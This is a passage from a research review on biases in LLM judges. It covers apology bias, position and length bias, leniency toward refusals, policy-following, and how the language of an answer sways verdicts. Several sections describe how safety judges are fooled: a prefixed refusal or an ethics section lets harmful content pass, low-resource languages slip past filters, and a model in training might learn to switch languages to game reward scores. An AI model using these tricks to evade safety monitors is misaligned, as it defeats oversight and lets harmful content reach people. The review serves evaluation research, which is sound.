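Most of the evidence on apology bias comes from *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), which tested eleven judges from five model families. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts, and the researchers grouped several chatbots' answers into 2,303 pairs. Half the pairs concern child sexual abuse material, and the rest sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. The judges had to pick the safer answer or declare a tie, without explaining their choice.

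In one test, the researchers put an apology in front of a copy of an answer and asked the judge to compare the copy with the original. The correct verdict is a tie. A judge's score is the share of verdicts for the copy with the apology minus the share for the original.

The other test used answers by two different models. The researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers and measured the win-rate shift, then did the same for the other model and averaged the results. They repeated both tests with an invented citation and with a longer version of the answer. The table gives the results in percentage points. In the last column, a positive number means the judge favored the first answer, and a negative number the second.

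| Judge | Apology: near-identical | Apology: two models | Citation: near-identical | Citation: two models | Length: near-identical | Position: two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −10 | −3 | −25 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −4 | −7 | −14 | −15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +76 | +12 | −7 | −5 | −9 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −16 | −5 | −12 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | −19 | 0 | +8 | +18 |
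| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +2 | −1 | +1 | +4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −4 | 0 | −5 | −16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −9 | −5 | −22 | −1 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −3 | −5 | −5 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −48 | −8 | +8 | 0 |

When GPT-4 Turbo compared two copies of the same answer, it almost always called the one with the apology safer, but the same apology moved its win rates by only 15 points when the answers came from two models. Under the model with g and b, even a slight preference can decide between two otherwise identical answers. The score of 97 therefore shows a consistent preference, but not necessarily a strong one. Many of the original answers may also have been refusals already, and another apology would add little to those.

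Command R showed the opposite preference in both tests, and the apology hardly changed Command R Plus's judgments. The bias is common among these judges, but its direction varies.

Neither test shows how often an apology leads a judge to prefer a harmful answer over a safe one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to both safe and harmful answers and did not report separate results for the two.

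A judge's agreement with people was a poor guide to its robustness. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge most sensitive to apologies, agreed with the human majority on 67% of pairs, while Command R Plus agreed on only 62%. Across all eleven judges, agreement ranged from 62% to 71%. Some of the disagreement arose because the annotators and the judges had different instructions. When two answers were equally safe, the researchers encouraged the annotators to pick the better-written or more useful one, but told the judges to call a tie.

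### Other cues and panels of judges

When the two answers came from different models, their order affected safety verdicts more than apologies did. Nine of the eleven judges had a position shift of 4 to 29 points. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet favored the second answer, as they had in Shi and colleagues' tests on chat and software design. GPT-4o also favored the second answer here, though it had favored the first in those tests.

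Order had little effect on most judges when the answers were nearly identical. This seems to contradict the prediction that order matters most when answers are equally good. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that the judges declared a tie because they could detect that the two texts were the same. Two different answers that are equally safe lack that similarity. The exceptions were Llama 3 8B, which shifted 64 points toward the first of the near-identical answers, and Command R, which shifted 36 points toward the second.

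Length made almost no difference when judges compared two models' answers, shifting every win rate by less than 2.5 points. When the answers were nearly identical, several judges preferred the shorter version. In Soumik's chat experiment, by contrast, Llama 3.3-70B and both Gemini models favored padded answers. The studies used mostly different judges, and the judges were asked different questions. A judge picking the safer answer has less reason to reward apparent thoroughness than one picking the better answer.

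No judge clearly favored invented citations, and most marked them down. This may be good judgment for misinformation, because a false source makes a false claim more persuasive. But only 131 of the 2,303 pairs concern misinformation, so that cannot explain the whole pattern. Adding a friendly closing offer of further help changed no judge's win rates by more than 2 points.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then tested whether a majority vote among several judges would remove these biases. Their best panel consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Claude and Llama favor opposite positions by similar amounts, so their position biases should partly cancel out. The panel was less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and position still affected it. Claude and Llama both favor apologies, and together they can outvote Command R Plus. The researchers chose the three judges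 using the same results on which they evaluated the panel, so it may do worse on new answers.

### Newer judges and clearly harmful answers

All eleven judges date from 2023 or 2024. An experiment in *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) included more recent judges and more closely resembled the chemtrail example. The judges marked 300 harmful answers one at a time as safe or unsafe. The researchers then put a brief refusal before each otherwise unchanged answer and counted how many correct "unsafe" verdicts became "safe".

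With the refusal, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct verdicts, and Llama Guard 4, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, changed 8.3%. The refusal had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.4%), Qwen-Plus (0.7%) or gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, OpenAI's open safety classifier (0.3%). DeepSeek-Chat changed 3.5%, but it was inconsistent on 4.8% of answers when the researchers repeated the unaltered prompt, so its changes may be random.

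The changes in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were mostly systematic. When Zhou and colleagues ran it three times on each altered answer and took the majority verdict, the rate of changed verdicts fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. The rate also varied with the kind of harm, from 46% for disinformation to zero for the 17 answers about malware and hacking. The researchers suggest that an added sentence blends in better with prose than with code.

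Changing the judge's instructions worked much better than repeating the test. The original prompt already warned GPT-4o-mini that an answer could begin with a refusal and still be unsafe. A shorter prompt that told it to ignore tone and framing and consider only whether the answer contained usable harmful content cut the rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that, even without an added refusal, the prompt's wording alone changed the measured share of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points for one judge.

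Apology bias is therefore avoidable, at least for this kind of cue. Some cautious language made judges stricter. When Zhou and colleagues added a disclaimer to the harmful answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten that it had previously missed and missed no new ones. However, the general-purpose judges were small or mid-sized models. The added text also contained more than a refusal, so the refusal may not explain the whole effect.

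### Warnings in the joint multilingual exercise

Chatbots also combine caution with harmful content in answers that no experimenter has altered. Such answers were a recurring problem in the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Government institutes and offices from several countries, led by Singapore's, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and nonviolent crime, and attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. An unnamed third model judged the answers, and human annotators checked its verdicts.

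The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of verdicts in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu, at 15.0%. Most often, they disagreed because the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The organizers do not report how many disagreements had this cause, and their disagreement rates do not show how often the judge was more lenient than the annotators.

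One prompt asked how to run an advertising campaign with a deepfake of a brand's spokesperson without permission. Both chatbots refused when the prompt was in English. When it was in Telugu, one chatbot gave step-by-step instructions and ended with a short section on ethics. The judge called this answer acceptable because it discussed ethics.

This is one example, so it does not show how often the mistake occurs in Telugu or any other language. The chatbot answered entirely in English, so trouble reading Telugu cannot explain the judge's mistake. The exercise also found warnings followed by harmful help in responses to English prompts, especially those about privacy.

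Other disagreements were less clear-cut. In one, a user asked whether a named person's lock of hair could be used for a DNA test. The chatbot described the practical requirements and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer as factual and suitably cautious, while the annotator thought that its tone and detail encouraged the test. The judge and the annotator may simply have applied different standards for how much information is too much.

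### How judges and users rate refusals

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) measured moderation bias by comparing judges' verdicts with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and choose between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same 49,938 pairs of answers as the users, all from single-turn conversations. Like the users, the models could choose either answer or a tie.

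Pasch used a classifier to sort the answers. In an ethical refusal, the chatbot declines because the request may be harmful, illegal or inappropriate. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks an ability or information, such as access to current news. In an answer with a disclaimer, it expresses a reservation but still tries to help. The classifier matched human labels 88% of the time.

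The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for each kind of answer. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 − 33 = +3 | 46 − 44 = +2 | 50 − 47 = +3 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38 − 34 = +4 | 46 − 46 = 0 | 49 − 49 = 0 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 − 51 = −43 | 31 − 50 = −19 | 27 − 58 = −31 |
| Technical refusal | 16 − 46 = −30 | 27 − 59 = −32 | 24 − 66 = −42 |

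GPT-4o and Llama both judged ethical refusals more favorably than users did. The refusals' win rate minus their loss rate was 24 points higher with GPT-4o than with users, and 12 points higher with Llama. This is a fairer measure than the win rate alone, which exaggerates the gap by making ethical refusals look nearly four times as successful with GPT-4o as with users (31% against 8%). Users declared many more ties than the judges did, so ordinary answers also won more often with the judges.

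The judges were more lenient than users only toward ethical refusals. GPT-4o penalized technical refusals about as much as users did, and Llama penalized them more. The pattern remained when Pasch adjusted for the answer's length, its similarity to the prompt and the type of answer it competed against. After these adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with users, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama.

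Pasch suspects that developers' safety training led the judges to rate ethical refusals highly, but the study did not test this. Comparing the same judge before and after safety training would test it more directly.

### Bias or a different standard?

Moderation bias is a bias in one of the word's two senses, a systematic difference from human verdicts. That difference does not show that the judges' verdicts are wrong, and Pasch declines to say which verdicts are right. If a user asks for instructions to commit a crime, a refusal may deserve to win even though the user dislikes it.

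User votes are a poor standard for judging whether a chatbot should have refused, because people may dislike refusals almost regardless of the user's intent. *EvalTree* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena voters tended to prefer toxic answers to nontoxic ones, which were often refusals. In the user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), how the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in people's ethical judgments, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. Direct refusals drew the most negative reactions.

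Pasch's categories do not separate justified refusals from needless ones. *WildReward* (2026), a project that trains reward models on real conversations, makes this distinction by checking whether the request was harmful, and RM-Bench includes both prompts a model should refuse and prompts it should answer. GPT-4o's leniency toward refusals could reflect a reasonable safety policy if it were confined to harmful requests, but it would reward chatbots for being unhelpful if it extended to harmless ones.

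The case for calling the difference a bias is stronger when the judge has been given a standard to apply. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges altered safety policies, including one that declared any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, following the altered policies would have required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5%.

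The judges could follow the policies better than this suggests. When Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. They evidently understood much of the new policy but relied on their own idea of safety when the task used that word. In the main experiments, the judges classified users' requests rather than chatbots' answers, though the researchers report a consistent pattern for answers.

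Even when a company states that it permits a topic, a judge could therefore apply a different policy, and that policy varies by judge. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a Haiku model from Anthropic called most answers in one category unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields. Other judges were more permissive about the same answers.

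Apology bias is harder to defend as a difference in safety standards. A sincere warning might reasonably count in a response's favor, but no sensible policy would rate the chemtrail tweets as safer because the chatbot first claimed it could not write them.

### Refusals in ordinary chat

Pasch's data come from ordinary chat, so moderation bias is not limited to safety tests. Ethical refusals still lost more often than they won with both judges. The bias is only that the judges penalized these refusals less than users did.

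GPT-4o's leniency toward refusals should usually have little effect on a general chat ranking, because only 2.6% of the answers were ethical refusals. Counting a tie as half a win, the leniency adds about 12 points per refusal, which would raise the overall score of a model that refused this often by about 0.3 points. A model that refused 20% of requests on ethical grounds would gain about 2.4 points if the leniency stayed the same.

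Apology bias is less evident in chat. Neither judge rewarded an ethical disclaimer followed by an answer, which is the closest match in Pasch's data to an apology followed by an answer. Yet GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B both strongly favored apologies when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked them which answer was safer. The question may explain the difference, since caution is more relevant to safety than to overall quality. It may also matter that the disclaimers came from the chatbots and often suited the request, whereas the apologies were artificial. Asking the same judge both questions about the same altered answers would separate these explanations.

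## Effects of the language in which an answer is written

The language of an answer can affect a judge's verdict in four ways. Suppose a judge marks answers about photosynthesis in English and Swahili:

- The judge may be less accurate in Swahili. For example, it may pick the better of two English answers 90% of the time but the better of two Swahili answers only 65% of the time.
- It may give different verdicts on translations of the same answer, such as passing the English version and failing the Swahili one.
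- It may favor English when an English answer competes with a Swahili one.
- A bias that also exists in English, such as position bias, may be stronger or weaker in Swahili.

Any of these effects can occur without the others. A judge may be right 80% of the time in both languages and still often give different verdicts in the two, because it makes mistakes on different questions in each. It may also compare two Swahili answers poorly but not favor English answers over Swahili ones. Researchers worry most about low-resource languages such as Swahili, Yoruba and Telugu, which have little text available for training models.

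### Accuracy when both answers are in the same language

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared judges' accuracy in 15 languages. They used professional translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge covering 57 subjects. For each of 11,478 questions, they paired the right option with a wrong one and told the judge to reply with only "1" or "2". The seven judges were GPT-5.1, two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.3-70B, the multilingual model Aya-Expanse-32B and two models trained for judging, Prometheus-2 and M-Prometheus-14B.

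The judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in the two African languages, Swahili and Yoruba. Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Qwen3 model did little better than chance in those two. The amount of training text cannot fully explain this pattern, because the judges did better in Italian than in Chinese and Japanese, which have more text on the web. Zhou, Luo and colleagues suggest that similarity to English also matters.

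The judges ranked in much the same order in every language. Among the open models, the best was always Llama-3.3-70B or the larger Qwen3 model, so a developer choosing among these judges for Bengali could get some guidance from the judges' English results. However, the test is closer to a two-option exam than to judging essays, so a judge may fail in Yoruba because it cannot recall the relevant fact in that language, even if it would assess a longer Yoruba answer sensibly.

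Accuracy also falls in Chinese, a language with plenty of training text. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used GPT-4.1 Mini to translate the 419 answer pairs of LLMBar into Chinese and into the mixture of Chinese and English that bilingual people often write. The table gives four judges' accuracy, counting a tie as half right, and the share of verdicts that differed between the English and Chinese versions.

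| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed | Verdicts that differed, English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% |

More verdicts changed than the fall in accuracy suggests, because some that were wrong in English were right in Chinese. For Claude Haiku 4.5, about 9% of verdicts went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right.

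Some of these changes may have nothing to do with language. Yin ran each English prompt only once per order, so the results do not show how many verdicts would have changed if the same prompt had been run again. The translations may also have removed or added mistakes. An automatic check flagged 19 of the 419 items as risky, and without them the judges still changed 9% to 14% of their verdicts when the text was in Chinese or mixed. However, the check looked for missing text and altered numbers, and could not detect whether a translation had kept the meaning.

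### Different verdicts on translations of the same answer

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested whether judges give translations of the same answer the same mark. It covered 25 languages and five tasks: answering questions about a passage (XQuAD), school mathematics problems (MGSM), translation, summaries and dialogue. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B. They saw one answer at a time, which they marked correct or incorrect in one test and scored from 1 to 5 in another. Every answer was the dataset's own correct one, so the judges should have accepted them all.

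Fu and Liu measured agreement between languages with kappa, which compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Cohen's kappa measures how often a judge's verdicts in two languages agree beyond what chance would produce, and Fleiss' kappa does the same for any number of languages. Suppose a judge accepts 80 of 100 answers in English and 80 of their translations in Telugu. If the verdicts in the two languages were unrelated, they would still match on 68% of answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually match on 84%, Cohen's kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

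Kappa can be low even when the verdicts nearly always match. If a judge accepts 97% of the answers in each language, its verdicts would match 94.2% of the time by chance, so an actual match rate of 96% gives a kappa of only 0.31. The judges here should have accepted every answer, and the closer they came to doing so, the more each mismatch lowered kappa.

The table gives Fu and Liu's results for two tasks. The "same verdict" columns, derived from the other two figures, show how often the judge would give an answer the same mark in two languages picked at random.

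| Judge | XQuAD: accepted | Kappa | Same verdict | MGSM: accepted | Kappa | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0.14 | 96% | 75% | 0.19 | 69% |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 97% | 0.30 | 96% | 56% | 0.19 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93% | 0.36 | 92% | 76% | 0.26 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 0.37 | 91% | 85% | 0.24 | 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 0.07 | 69% | 64% | 0.10 | 59% |

Fu and Liu report an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, though their detailed results average 0.24 for right-or-wrong marks and 0.17 for scores. They conclude that the judges are not yet reliable across languages and that GPT-4o is the most consistent. On XQuAD, GPT-3.5's kappa is less than half of GPT-4o's, yet GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict more often and accepted more of the correct answers. A low kappa in this study is therefore weak evidence of a language effect when the acceptance rate is near 100%. These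 results don't show that GPT-3.5 is the better judge, because the test had no wrong answers and a judge that accepted everything would also do well.

The judges are inconsistent across languages in mathematics by either measure. Even GPT-4o would mark about one in five correct solutions differently when they were written in two languages, and Aya-Expanse-32B would do so for two in five. These judges were also too strict, rejecting between 15% and 44% of the correct answers.

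Agreement with English depended on the language. On XQuAD, Cohen's kappa between the English verdicts and those for Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On MGSM, it was around 0.2 for many languages, and between English and Telugu it was 0.002 for Llama-3.3-70B. In other words, whether Llama accepted a solution in English gave almost no indication of whether it would accept the same solution in Telugu. (Fu and Liu quote this figure although Llama is not among the three judges they name for the comparison with English.)

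Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya, despite its multilingual training. Asking GPT-4o to explain its score raised its kappa on XQuAD from 0.25 to 0.32, but on translations only from 0.11 to 0.13. Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote among Llama, Qwen and Aya. They compare the vote with the worst of the three models, and it was usually more consistent. Its kappa for right-or-wrong marks was 0.32 on XQuAD and 0.22 on MGSM, both lower than Qwen's alone, but on dialogue and summaries the vote was more consistent than any of the three.

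### Higher scores for low-resource languages

Kappa measures how consistent verdicts are between languages, but not which language receives higher scores. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found that judges give higher scores to answers in lower-resource languages, which they understand less well.

One study used RewardBench, which pairs better and worse answers to questions on chat, safety and reasoning, along with human-checked translations into 22 languages. Four prompted judges scored each answer from 1 to 5, and four reward models scored it on their own scales. Among the prompted judges, average scores for the same material differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic received some of the highest scores, and English, French, Italian and Spanish some of the lowest. The reward models tended to give higher average scores to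 languages with a smaller share of web text (rank correlation −0.81).

The judges agreed mainly on which languages were at the extremes. Correlations between pairs of judges over all 23 languages were moderate at best, and some were near zero. The prompted judges also received their instructions in the language of the answer, so the translated instructions may have caused part of the shift. The reward models showed the same tendency without instructions, which suggests that the instructions were not the main cause.

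A judge that gives higher scores in one language than in another can still reach the same pairwise verdicts in both. Suppose a judge gives a good answer 3.2 and a bad one 2.7 in English, but 3.7 and 3.2 in Hindi. It ranks the good answer first in both languages. But if a developer accepts every answer that scores at least 3, they will reject the bad answer in English and accept it in Hindi.

One of the reward models, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, behaved much like this on safety questions. It ranked the better answer first in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. With the same threshold for all languages, 23% of English answers passed, compared with 67% of Ukrainian answers. One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse answer accepted that premise. The model scored this answer −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

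Zhou, Resck and colleagues warn that harmful text in low-resource languages may therefore pass safety filters more easily. However, the pass rates combine good and bad answers, so they do not measure how many harmful answers would get through. A model in training might also learn to switch languages to get higher scores, though the researchers did not test this.

Repeating the experiment with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, which the paper calls frontier judges, produced the same pattern. On safety questions, the difference between the highest and lowest average scores across languages was 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.28 for Qwen3-32B. Both models date from 2025 and neither was the largest in its family, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest judges of 2026.

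A separate threshold for each language reduced the gap in pass rates by 61% on average. But this method relies on software to identify the language, and the software can mislabel text that mixes languages. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues put English wording around Hindi content, a language detector labeled 44% of the prompts as English. The system then applied the lower English threshold to those prompts, and the overall pass rate rose from 50% to 75%.

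Earlier studies differ on the direction of the shift. Zhou, Luo and colleagues summarize several as showing lower scores for low-resource languages. Yet a 2024 study by Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when the people disagreed, especially in low-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. Different proportions of good and bad answers could explain some of the conflict. A judge that distinguishes poorly between good and bad answers may give both a middling score, which raises the average when most answers are bad and lowers it when most are good. Reporting the scores of good and bad answers separately would show whether this happens.

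### When English competes with another language

Zhou, Luo and colleagues also had their judges choose between an English answer and one in another language. They put the right answer in English half the time and in the other language half the time, and did the same with the question. They measured preference for English as the judge's accuracy when the right answer was in English minus its accuracy when it was in the other language.

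An invented example with Swahili shows how the measure works:

| Language of the question | Accuracy, right answer in English | Accuracy, right answer in Swahili | Preference for English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85% | 60% | +25 points |
| Swahili | 75% | 70% | +5 points |

When the question is in English, the judge picks the English answer in 85% of cases where that answer is right and in 40% where it is wrong. The English answer is right half the time, but the judge picks it 62.5% of the time. The measure of bias is twice this excess of 12.5 points. A judge with no language preference would score zero, even if it often chose the wrong answer.

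When the question was in English, most judges preferred English answers to answers in another language. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya-Expanse-32B still nearly always favored English, M-Prometheus-14B nearly always favored the other language, and Prometheus-2's preference varied with the language being compared with English. Some of the apparent preference for English may therefore be a preference for an answer in the language of the question. That would usually be sensible, since someone who asks in Swahili probably wants a reply in Swahili, but the prompt had told the judges to ignore the answer's language.

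Zhou, Luo and colleagues conclude that the language of the answer matters more than that of the question. In the mixed-language tests, they define the effect of the answer's language as the average preference for English, which is 15 points in the example. They define the effect of the question's language as the change in average accuracy when the question is no longer in English, which is zero in the example because accuracy averages 72.5% either way. For Portuguese and French, translating the question out of English raised every judge's accuracy.

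The researchers draw the same conclusion from tests in which both answers were in one language, but the printed formulas for those tests swap the two effects. If the calculations followed the formulas as printed, the results would support the opposite conclusion. The mixed-language formulas do not have this problem. GPT-5.1's mixed-language results still need some caution because, to save money, the researchers ran that judge with the answers in only one order.

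Yin found no general preference for English. In a separate test, the four judges compared a good English answer with its Chinese translation and could declare a tie, which they did in 82% to 98% of cases. In the rest, every judge chose the Chinese version more often than the English one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the clearest preference, choosing Chinese in 15.0% of comparisons and English in 2.6%.

The two studies may differ largely because of whether the judge can call a tie. A judge with a slight preference for English will call a tie when the answers have the same content, but if it must choose and cannot tell which answer is right, that preference can decide the verdict. Yin's test also covers only Chinese, whereas the other study includes languages that the judges read much less well. The language of the question could matter too, but Yin does not specify it for the translation test.

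Judges prefer English answers in direct comparisons but give them low scores when rating them on their own, and these findings are hard to reconcile. The two studies that reported them both used Aya-Expanse-32B and M-Prometheus-14B, so a difference in judges is probably not the whole explanation. Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that a judge applies a lower standard to an answer in an unfamiliar language and so scores it generously. When the same judge chooses between two answers, it may pick the one it understands better. Nobody has yet tested this by having the same judges both score and compare the same translated answers.

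### Does unfamiliar wording explain the effect?

To explain self-preference, some researchers have proposed that judges favor text with low perplexity. If so, a preference for English might be only a preference for familiar wording. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested this by comparing each judge's preference between two answers with the difference in the answers' perplexity.

An exam option can have high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently. To reduce this problem, the researchers had the judge answer the question in its own words. GPT-4.1 then rewrote both options in that style, and the researchers calculated perplexity only over the words that expressed the answer.

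M-Prometheus-14B tended to favor the answer that was more familiar to it, as measured by lower perplexity. The correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge favored an English answer more when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. Adding language to the statistical model improved its predictions, with the largest gains for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much smaller ones for Chinese.

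However, perplexity may be a poor measure of how unfamiliar a language is, because it is an average over tokens and models split text in low-resource languages into more tokens. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that average surprise per token was nearly the same in all 23 of their languages, while total surprise for the same text varied by a factor of 2.6. A Yoruba answer may therefore be much less familiar to a judge than its perplexity suggests. Unfamiliarity could still explain some of the effect that Zhou, Luo and colleagues attribute to language beyond perplexity.

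When Zhou, Resck and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by total surprise instead, they found that reward models gave higher scores in less familiar languages, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But total surprise also rises with the number of tokens, so a reward model that favors longer texts could produce the same correlation. Evidence from two prompted judges avoids this problem. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B gave higher average scores in the languages where their own repeated verdicts were less consistent, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65.

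Uncertainty does not fully explain the effect of language either. An answer's language helped predict every reward model's scores even after accounting for total surprise. Within a single language, the more surprising chat answers tended to receive lower scores. If uncertainty alone raised scores, more surprising answers should have scored higher within each language as well as between languages.

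### Why mathematics looks safe in one study and not in another

Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that the gap in accuracy between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. They suggest that technical questions depend less on culture and more on content that is the same in every language. Fu and Liu, by contrast, found some of the lowest agreement between languages in mathematics. Both studies used Llama-3.3-70B and Aya-Expanse-32B as judges, so the choice of judges cannot fully explain the contrast.

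This is partly because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a judge accepts 75 of 100 correct solutions in English and 75 in Telugu. Its accuracy is the same in both languages, but if the verdicts in one are unrelated to those in the other, they match on only 62.5% of solutions and kappa is zero. A subject can therefore show no loss of accuracy even when its verdicts are very inconsistent across languages.

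The effect of language also depends on the judging task. Fu and Liu's judges decided whether a single answer was right, so a judge that became stricter in Telugu would reject solutions it accepted in English. In the other study, the judge chose the better of two options, so extra strictness toward both would not change the choice.

The questions also differed. MGSM consists of word problems, so a judge that misreads the text will get the calculation wrong. The XQuAD prompts included the passage containing the answer, but on MGSM the judges had no reference solution and had to solve problems of several steps while writing no more than two sentences of explanation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues' exam questions require less reading in some technical subjects, though the researchers removed questions whose options were only formulas or numbers.

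Low starting accuracy may also partly explain the small gap in mathematics. The open judges in the exam test had to answer immediately, without working through calculations, which probably hurt them more in mathematics than in psychology. A judge that starts closer to chance has less accuracy to lose, so a comparison of subjects would need to adjust for starting accuracy before concluding that mathematical judgment holds up better in other languages.

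### Position and length bias in other languages

In Yin's experiment, the judges saw every pair of answers in both orders, so the results also show whether order affects their verdicts more outside English. The table gives the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the order was reversed.

| Judge | English | Chinese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.3% | 11.5% | 12.7% |
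| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.3% | 16.0% | 22.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.6% | 15.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 15.0% | 16.7% | 19.1% |
| Average | 12.1% | 14.9% | 18.1% |

All four judges were least consistent in mixed text and most consistent in English. A judge can become less consistent because its position bias grows or because it has more trouble telling the answers apart. Only Gemini increasingly favored one position, choosing the first answer 54% of the time in English, 57% in Chinese and 59% in mixed text. The other three chose it between 49% and 54% of the time throughout, so their extra inconsistency looks more like uncertainty.

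Language had a small effect here compared with the material and the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on about 14% of these English LLMBar pairs, in which one answer is clearly better. It changed its verdict on more than 90% of the news summaries that Zhang and colleagues gave it, where two summaries of the same article may be almost equally good.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) studied position and length bias in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. It is best read as a pilot because it tested one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, on ten reference answers per language. KC damaged each answer in five ways, such as cutting the end or changing a number, and asked the judge to choose between the original and the damaged version.

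| Language | Accuracy | Same verdict in both orders | Chose the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 3 of 40 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 10 of 40 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 7 of 40 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 7 of 40 |

To test length bias, KC repeated sentences at the end of an answer, which made it longer and worse. This padding misled the judge more often in Hindi than in English, but the difference is only seven verdicts. The verdicts are also not independent, because each reference answer appears four times, with two amounts of padding, each in two orders.

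Consistency dropped more in Swahili, which fits the judge's lower accuracy there. The judge's preference for one position remained small in all four languages, so in Swahili it seems to have guessed more often rather than favored the first or second answer more strongly. One of the alterations, which removed capitalized words and other likely names, may also have worked differently across languages, because Hindi and Arabic are written without capital letters.

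KC combines accuracy, consistency and the two biases into a reliability score. The paper's text gives an average score of 0.614 and a gap of 23 points between Hindi and Swahili, but its table gives an average of 0.665 and a gap of 16.4 points. The 23 is probably the gap as a percentage of the Hindi score. Neither the pilot nor Yin's study shows that a bias reverses direction with language, and there is too little evidence to say whether the size of length bias changes with language.

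### How often researchers check judges in low-resource languages

Little direct evidence supports most uses of LLM judges in low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. A keyword search found 650 papers that mention LLM judges, but only 33 used them to evaluate answers in multilingual or low-resource settings. Nineteen of these papers included at least one low-resource language, and in eight of them at least half of the languages were low-resource.

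Coverage was also uneven. Six of those eight papers focused mainly on South Asian languages. The only sub-Saharan African languages in the whole set were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba, and no paper covered an Indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific Islands. GPT models were judges in 26 of the 33 papers and the only judges in ten, so a weakness in these models could affect much of this research.

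The review found 23 papers that compared the judge with people or known answers in at least one language. That language was sometimes English, where such checks were least needed. One paper built a judge of dialogue for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three others used judges in low-resource languages without checking them against people or known answers.

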